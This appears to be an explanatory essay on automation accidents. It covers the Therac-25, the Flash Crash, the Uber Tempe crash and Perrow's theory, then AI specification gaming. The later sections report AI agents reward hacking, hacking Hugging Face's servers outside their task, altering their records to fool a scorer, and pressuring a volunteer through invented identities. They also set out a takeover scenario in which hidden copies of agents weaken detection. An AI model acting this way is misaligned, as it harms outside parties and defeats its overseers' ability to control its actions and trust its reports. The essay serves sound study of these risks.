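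The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it used about 100 times as much current and fired the beam at a target to produce X-rays. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

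An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL did not duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25s, which gave six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) by the computer scientists Leveson and Turner, who worked from lawsuits and government records. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation used at the time.

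| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower | Skin ulcer, surgery and minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
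| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Brain damage; died after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer |

In the Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then noticed the mistake and corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the software checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If she finished her correction after the checking stopped but before the eight seconds ended, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription and a message that the beam was ready.

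After the first overdose in Tyler, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also displayed a dose that was much too low, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured radiation. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again as he was trying to get off the table. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

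The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The program used a counter to record whether it still needed to check the turntable's position, and zero meant it did not. It added one to the counter on every pass through the setup routine. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The overdose occurred because the operator pressed a button at exactly that moment.

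The best evidence on the cause comes from the Therac-20, whose software contained the same editing fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the fault. The same fault killed patients in Tyler, but in Chicago it only blew fuses because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

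AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. After the Hamilton accident, the company blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, and later told hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner therefore reject "software error" as a sufficient explanation. They blame the removal of the hardware safeguards, poor software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates and the company's failure to follow up reports of injuries.

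AECL could correct each fault in the code but could not know how many were left. It eventually added hardware that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software did. Yet Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that engineers in aviation, medicine and nuclear power were still often replacing hardware safeguards with software.

### Automated traders reacting to one another

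On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes before recovering (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). The main trading programs in this "Flash Crash" ran without malfunctioning, following rules that worked well enough on ordinary days.

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, jointly investigated the market events of May 6, 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their main findings to September 30 of that year. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day on May 6. By mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). At 2:32 p.m., one investment firm started using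 a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, whose value depended on a broad index of US shares.

The regulators found that the firm had set the program to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But much of the trading that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

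This created a feedback loop. If 100,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program was set to sell 9,000 in the next. If other computers quickly resold those contracts and pushed trading up to 200,000, it was set to sell 18,000. The program did not slow down when prices fell. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

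The regulators concluded that automated selling and other trading programs can together drive out buyers quickly, and that heavy trading is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb sales. The blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprinted these lessons. Chilton stressed that there was no single culprit. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. His manipulation may have added to the pressure on prices, but it could do so only because other traders and their programs reacted to his orders.

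Testing each program separately would probably not have revealed the danger. The selling program's rule was risky mainly because of how other firms' programs behaved, and no firm could see or control all of them. The five-second pause worked without anyone having to understand the whole market, because it gave people and programs time to start buying again.

### A pedestrian the software never recognized

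On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data, and the figures below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

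| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed this to "other", an unknown object, and treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Returned to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and held back braking for one second |
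| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The car could have stopped in roughly 40 metres, even with the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly the system could brake. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

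Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. By then the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

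The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber and Volvo feared that it and Uber's self-driving system would interfere with each other. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors.

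This left the operator as the last safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB considers such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Uber had cameras to check whether operators were paying attention but rarely reviewed the recordings.

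The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment. Still, Uber had relied heavily on the operator. The company knew that its system was unfinished, gave one person the dull job of watching it, and had switched off a system that could have braked when the operator did not.

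### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to fail eventually, however hard people try to run them safely. He developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called these failures "normal accidents" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they happen rarely.

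In Perrow's theory, systems prone to serious accidents have two properties. They are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step quickly leads to the next, with little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department can usually wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand fairly well how it can fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine unexpectedly and cause great damage before anyone understands what is happening.

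The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, before counting larger combinations. Adding safety devices also adds parts, which can create new ways to fail. Perrow also saw a conflict in managing such systems, because operators need freedom to improvise when interactions are complex but must follow central instructions quickly and exactly when coupling is tight.

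Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, answered by studying organizations that run dangerous systems with few accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor who notices a hazard can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes without expecting punishment. The researchers concluded that an organization can switch between central control and local judgment, which Perrow had thought very difficult.

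The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is an example of such a record, though Leveson discusses it for a different reason. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. According to Leveson, the Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average before that, and in the following 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. At the old rate it would have lost about 18. Better technology probably deserves some of the credit, and the record leaves out the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 without SUBSAFE certification. Still, such a large improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that effort makes little difference. The programme requires people to justify safety decisions with evidence that somebody can verify, such as a measurement or a test, rather than with a predicted probability.

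Perrow's defenders can point to *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in which the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of near-accidents in the American nuclear weapons system, whose safety record had seemed excellent. A long period without disaster may partly be luck. But Perrow's theory is hard to test, because an accident appears to confirm it and a clean record can be explained by saying that the accident has not happened yet. The Berkeley researchers chose organizations that were already successful, so they could not easily show that less successful ones lacked the same habits.

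The Flash Crash fits Perrow's theory best, because many firms' programs interacted in unplanned ways and faster than people could follow. The Therac-25 fits less well. Its software faults involved obscure interactions, but simple hardware would have made them harmless, as it did in Chicago. Williams's death can be explained without a theory of complexity.

The Tempe crash supports both sides. Uber switched off a safety system because it might have interfered with another, which is the kind of problem Perrow predicted. But Uber did find a way to keep Volvo's braking available while its own system was driving, though only after someone had died. Perrow's theory is more useful as a warning about where to expect trouble than as proof that nobody can prevent it.

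### Does automation become safer with experience?

Engineers can learn from an accident and install the correction in every copy of a machine. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it. Fortune reports that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This shows that Uber could correct known faults, but not how the car would handle a situation nobody had foreseen.

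Earlier experience had not exposed the problem. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and other incidents involving the company's self-driving cars in the eighteen months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Anyone looking at that record could easily conclude that other drivers were the main danger.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. The hospital in Tyler treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before the first overdose there. Even if the risk had been 0.6% per patient, the hospital would have had about a 5% chance of treating 500 people without an accident. Experience also helped cause the overdoses, because the fault appeared only when an operator edited the treatment data quickly, and the operator in Tyler had become fast through practice.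 AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them to type faster.

Driverless taxis now provide much better evidence. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of human drivers with those of Waymo's taxis, which had driven 56.7 million miles without a person behind the wheel. They counted Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and estimated the human rate from crash records for similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Allowing for chance, the reduction at intersections was at least 87%.

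Waymo employees wrote the study, and Waymo supplied the mileage, though outsiders can check the crash reports. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. The study covered a few cities, mostly in warm places, and left out motorways. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

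Driverless cars have driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of their death rate with that of human drivers. Americans have roughly 1.1 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without one, so researchers would need at least that many miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that the fleet was no worse. Driverless cars that run the same software also have the same faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. An update can fix such a fault in every car at once, but it can also introduce a new one.

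Automation can become safer with experience when a machine does the same limited job millions of times, its failures are visible, and its makers investigate them. Experience is less useful for rare failures, and it can make the people who supervise a machine less careful. A Therac-25 operator testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's error messages, and a therapist at another clinic reported that there were about 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

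### What incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports about the same event. Most of the evidence comes from news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, a record and 56% more than in 2023.

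The number of AI incidents can rise because people use AI more, even if each use is no more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, a 56% increase in incidents would mean 22% fewer incidents per use. Nobody has a good measure of total use, so nobody can calculate the real rate. The main advantage of the driverless-car data is that researchers can divide crashes by miles.

Recorded accidents can also increase because more of them are reported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study from the 1980s which found that the Food and Drug Administration heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals. If the share reported had risen from 1% to 2%, the official count would have doubled even if the number of incidents had stayed the same. In 1990 Congress began requiring hospitals to report such incidents,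 so a rise in reports after that would not by itself have shown that medical devices were getting worse. Similarly, journalists who have become interested in AI will find incidents they would once have ignored.

Accident counts can also be too low. AECL knew of the Marietta overdose by March 1986, but the government apparently heard of it only after the accidents in Tyler. Companies may have similar reasons to keep quiet about accidents in which an AI agent used forbidden means during an internal test. Harms that develop slowly, such as a biased hiring program turning down good applicants, may never make the news.

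The total can also count a fatal crash and a chatbot's false statement about somebody as one incident each. The database includes deliberate misuse, such as scams with faked voices, as well as accidents. Its individual cases are therefore more informative than its annual total. Engineers can search them for failures in systems like their own, just as Therac-20 users checked their machines after hearing about the accidents in Tyler.

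## What happens when AI agents pursue a task by unintended means?

The Therac-25 and Uber's test car did not work as their engineers intended. An automated system can also satisfy its instructions or scoring rule exactly and still defeat their purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. For years the best-known examples came from computer games, but in July 2026 specification gaming led hundreds of AI agents to break into a company's servers.

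### A boat that never finished the race

In a classic early example from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. People understand that the aim is to finish the course, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used points as the measure of success. The program tried many actions and kept those that raised its score. It ended up circling in a lagoon, where it could hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored more than human players usually do.

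A software fault makes a machine depart from its programmers' design, as happened with the Therac-25, and a broken sensor gives a machine a wrong picture of its surroundings. The boat program followed its scoring rule and had an accurate enough picture of the game, so cleaner code or a better sensor would not have helped. The researchers would have had to change the rule, for example by giving points only for progress along the course.

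Greater skill can make this kind of failure worse. A boat program without the skill to find the lagoon would have had to race for its points. The selling program in the Flash Crash also followed a rule that left out something important, but it used a strategy its owners had chosen, while the boat program found one that nobody had planned.

OpenAI calls it reward hacking when a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, and says that all of today's leading language models do it. Training can strengthen this behaviour. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Developers can't simply penalize every shortcut, because users often want an agent to find a quicker way of doing a job.

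### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent is given a program with a security flaw and told to use that particular flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text, which it hands in as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant each to work alone, cut off from the public internet. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

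Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22% of the total, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They reconstructed events from the agents' messages and the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. When the investigators write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are mostly describing this written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that caused the behaviour.

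On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, let one another veto risky steps, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active.

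The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without using the intended flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would inspect their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive it. In fact, OpenAI's scoring program did not inspect the records, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

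Agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to search its servers for useful clues. The attack began in earnest on July 11, and about 700 agents eventually took part. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and some internal data. Most of the agents stopped running early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19.

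### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked rather than to steal answers. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. It judged that about 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scoring program and about 30 by solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

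OpenAI's own report instead describes agents whose goal was to cheat by finding solutions online. The accounts overlap, since another agent's record might contain both an answer and clues about the scoring. The difference still matters because a way to deceive the scorer would work for every task, whereas a stolen answer is useful for only one.

The agents generally recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts seldom changed what they did, but one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. A third agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the agent that had asked obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human,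 but none did.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the group. An agent that deliberately broke its own test could learn how the system responded, but would almost certainly fail its task. Other agents urged reluctant ones to do it anyway, and several did. The boat program, by contrast, only ever raised its own score. OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool.

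At least 96 agents, about 7% of those whose records the investigators saw, altered those records to show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they might have missed subtler ones. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and they rarely mentioned deceiving people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered output that Wijk and colleagues found in the records OpenAI gave them, though the two reports may refer to different logs.

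### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but they depended on the company for their data, and OpenAI could remove any information that was not public. It limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their evidence dates from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes this limit, which excluded both the first unauthorized messages, sent by agents during training in May, and later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems.

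Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that did most of the work, and they did not study how training had produced its behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' message board activity from July 7 to 13.

The three investigators had some 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was far too much for them to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize the records, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The basic sequence of events is fairly secure because messages and records support each other, but claims about motives are less certain.

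### Tests by the AI Security Institute

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found that agents in one of its exercises had attacked outsiders. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

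In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

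AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access for downloading tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to conclude that they could not succeed within the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish to what extent the agents believed that the people they were targeting were real.

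In September 2026 AISI published results from a test in which everything outside the agent was simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often models completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were off limits. AISI tested Astra before its release, again with the hacking filters off.

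| Test | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet: any unsanctioned action | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Live internet: any unsanctioned action | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Live internet: any unsanctioned action | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| Simulation: completed attack | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| Simulation: completed attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| Simulation: completed attack | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

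The percentages from the live test are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In the simulation, a model may behave differently if it detects signs that its surroundings are not real, which AISI considers the simulation's main limitation.

Completing an attack requires skill as well as a tendency to attack. If Astra and Sol had both tried in a third of their runs, the results would mean that Astra succeeded in about 88% of its attempts and Sol in about 19%. Skill probably does not explain the whole difference, since AISI found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models did. Astra occasionally attacked other systems even when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in bounds.

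Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is an improvement, but it doesn't protect anyone if the agent accepts an automatic reply as permission.

OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and OpenAI says Astra is better at staying within its authority. Both findings could be true, because a model can behave better on average in ordinary work but worse in rare situations that give it a reason to misbehave. Most everyday programming tasks offer little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI used what it knew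 of earlier incidents to look for a particular failure.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. AISI had assigned the break-in, so the result is evidence only of the models' ability. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. Still, agents that go outside their permitted limits can now do much more than they could in July.

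### Warning, obedience or carelessness?

Cotra is the most pessimistic of the three investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she explains that she had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. Instead, she found a large group working for days on ways to undermine the scoring process, some of them to their own disadvantage. She compares this with the typical known case from six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test to make it pass. Starting from that case, she writes, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

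She fears a scenario in which agents keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The copies recruit newer models, weaken the systems that should detect them, and gradually gain control of the company as it hands more of its work to AI. At the end of August 2026, she thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Nate Soares also sees the attack as a grave warning. His book with Yudkowsky argues that training does not reliably produce the goals developers want. The attack fits that argument, since OpenAI found that its training had rewarded cheating and that cheating had become more common as training went on.

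Cotra's reading accounts well for the scale of the attack, the cooperation and the altered records. Her "50%" is an impression, because nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Cotra acknowledges this and replies that they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scoring program. Her argument has the least evidence on whether future agents will have a reason to try to fool people.

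The writer Jamie Bartlett sees systems single-mindedly doing their task. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, presumably after the folk-tale spirits who grant wishes literally. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious.

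This view explains why impossible tasks dominated the message board and why the agents focused so much on a scoring program. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer it let them work. The view does less to explain why some agents ruined their own chances for the sake of others. The later investigation found that agents had written that they were out of bounds, which contradicts Fortune's suggestion in July that the AI did not know it was hacking. Single-mindedness is also not very reassuring, because Bostrom's paperclip machine is single-minded too.

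The journalist Eoin Higgins blames poor restriction and the AI industry's fondness for dramatic stories. There is evidence that restriction was poor. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs of trouble. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm during an earlier run of ExploitGym, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop it. After a more serious intrusion into one of its own systems, OpenAI made some changes and resumed testing on July 7, a day before the new message board appeared. AISI admits it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. The programmer Willison found the behaviour in AISI's test "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had internet access and no filters.

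The charge of storytelling is harder to assess. AI companies can profit when people think their products are formidable, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of its kind. But OpenAI is not the only source for the break-in, since Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. An interest in drama could explain some of the language people use to describe the attack, but it would not explain the records of what the agents did.

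Two comparisons help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of weak restrictions. In AISI's simulation, the filters were off for all three models, yet the rate of completed attacks ranged from zero to 29.2%, so loose restrictions alone can't explain the difference. After the attack, OpenAI varied the restrictions instead. When it gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, their tendency to break into forbidden systems in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls some of this work preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but an effect of that size would make restrictions very important.

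A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise break into forbidden systems, 10 would still do so after the reduction, and the message board in July began with just one agent.

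## Is an accident today evidence about an intelligence explosion?

Cotra and Bartlett drew different conclusions from the same attack on Hugging Face. More detail about the attack would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about machines that nobody has built yet. An accident is evidence for one forecast over a rival only if it is more likely under that forecast, and even an expensive, frightening or fatal accident can be equally likely under both.

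### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a bad transition (an intelligence explosion that ends in extinction or a permanent loss of control) and an 80% chance to a good one. Suppose also that a certain kind of incident has an 80% chance of happening this year if the transition will be bad, and a 40% chance if it will be good.

We can imagine 100 possible worlds, 20 where the transition will be bad and 80 where it will be good. The incident happens in 16 of the bad worlds and 32 of the good ones. Someone who sees the incident must be in one of those 48 worlds, 16 of which are bad, so the chance of a bad transition rises from 20% to 33%. Someone who gets through the year without the incident must be in one of the other 52, only 4 of which are bad, so the chance falls to about 8%.

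The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the incident under the bad forecast divided by its probability under the good one, here 0.8/0.4, or 2. The odds of a bad transition start at 1 to 4, and the incident doubles them to 1 to 2. For a year without the incident, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, so the odds fall to a third of their starting value, or 1 to 12.

If a crash has a 50% chance of happening in either case, it happens in 10 of the bad worlds and 40 of the good ones, so the chance of a bad transition is still 10 in 50, or 20%. Robert Williams's death in 1979 is close to this case. A robot arm that cannot detect people will probably hit someone eventually, whatever happens when machines one day design better machines.

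Several incidents can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Three independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the chance from 20% to 67%. If all three came from the same training method, the second and third would add little evidence to the first. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a few models and could read one another's messages, so they are much closer to one observation than to 700.

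People who argue about accidents usually state only one of the two probabilities. A pessimist may reasonably say that a dangerous AI would probably cheat on its tests, but also has to say how often an AI that will turn out fine would cheat. Nobody can look up the answer, because there has been no intelligence explosion of either kind. The calculation can still show where two people disagree. When Willison called the agents' behaviour in AISI's test unsurprising, given their internet access and missing filters, he in effect gave it a high probability under both forecasts.

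One respondent to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, complained about its reading material: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." If the respondent meant that evidence has to amount to proof, that standard is too high. An incident that raises someone's probability of a bad transition from 20% to 33% is evidence, even though they still consider a good transition twice as likely.

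### Yampolskiy's extrapolation

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made one of the earliest attempts to forecast AI disasters from past failures. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016; the second author is evidently a joke) lists sixteen failures between 1959 and 2016. Yampolskiy thought the list showed an exponential trend. He predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable, and repeated the prediction in a journal article, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018).

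The list contains six failures from before 2015, four from 2015 and six from 2016. Yampolskiy tried to make it fair by leaving out deliberate attacks and including only the first case of each kind of failure. But Becker's objection to Kurzweil's milestones also applies, because someone compiling a list in 2016 will know more about 2016 than about 1986. Yampolskiy remarked that the list could grow almost without limit, depending on what counts as a failure.

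The list supports the claim about seriousness even less. Its most dangerous entry is probably from 1983, when an early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. Its entries for 2016 include a fatal car crash, but also a game that a champion Go program lost.

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for 2025 had passed that for 2024 by October. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by insurers and researchers, also argues that the worst incidents are becoming more serious. It contrasts a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. That comparison depends on starting in 2022, since the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine killed patients in the 1980s. The lawsuits are also only allegations until a court decides them.

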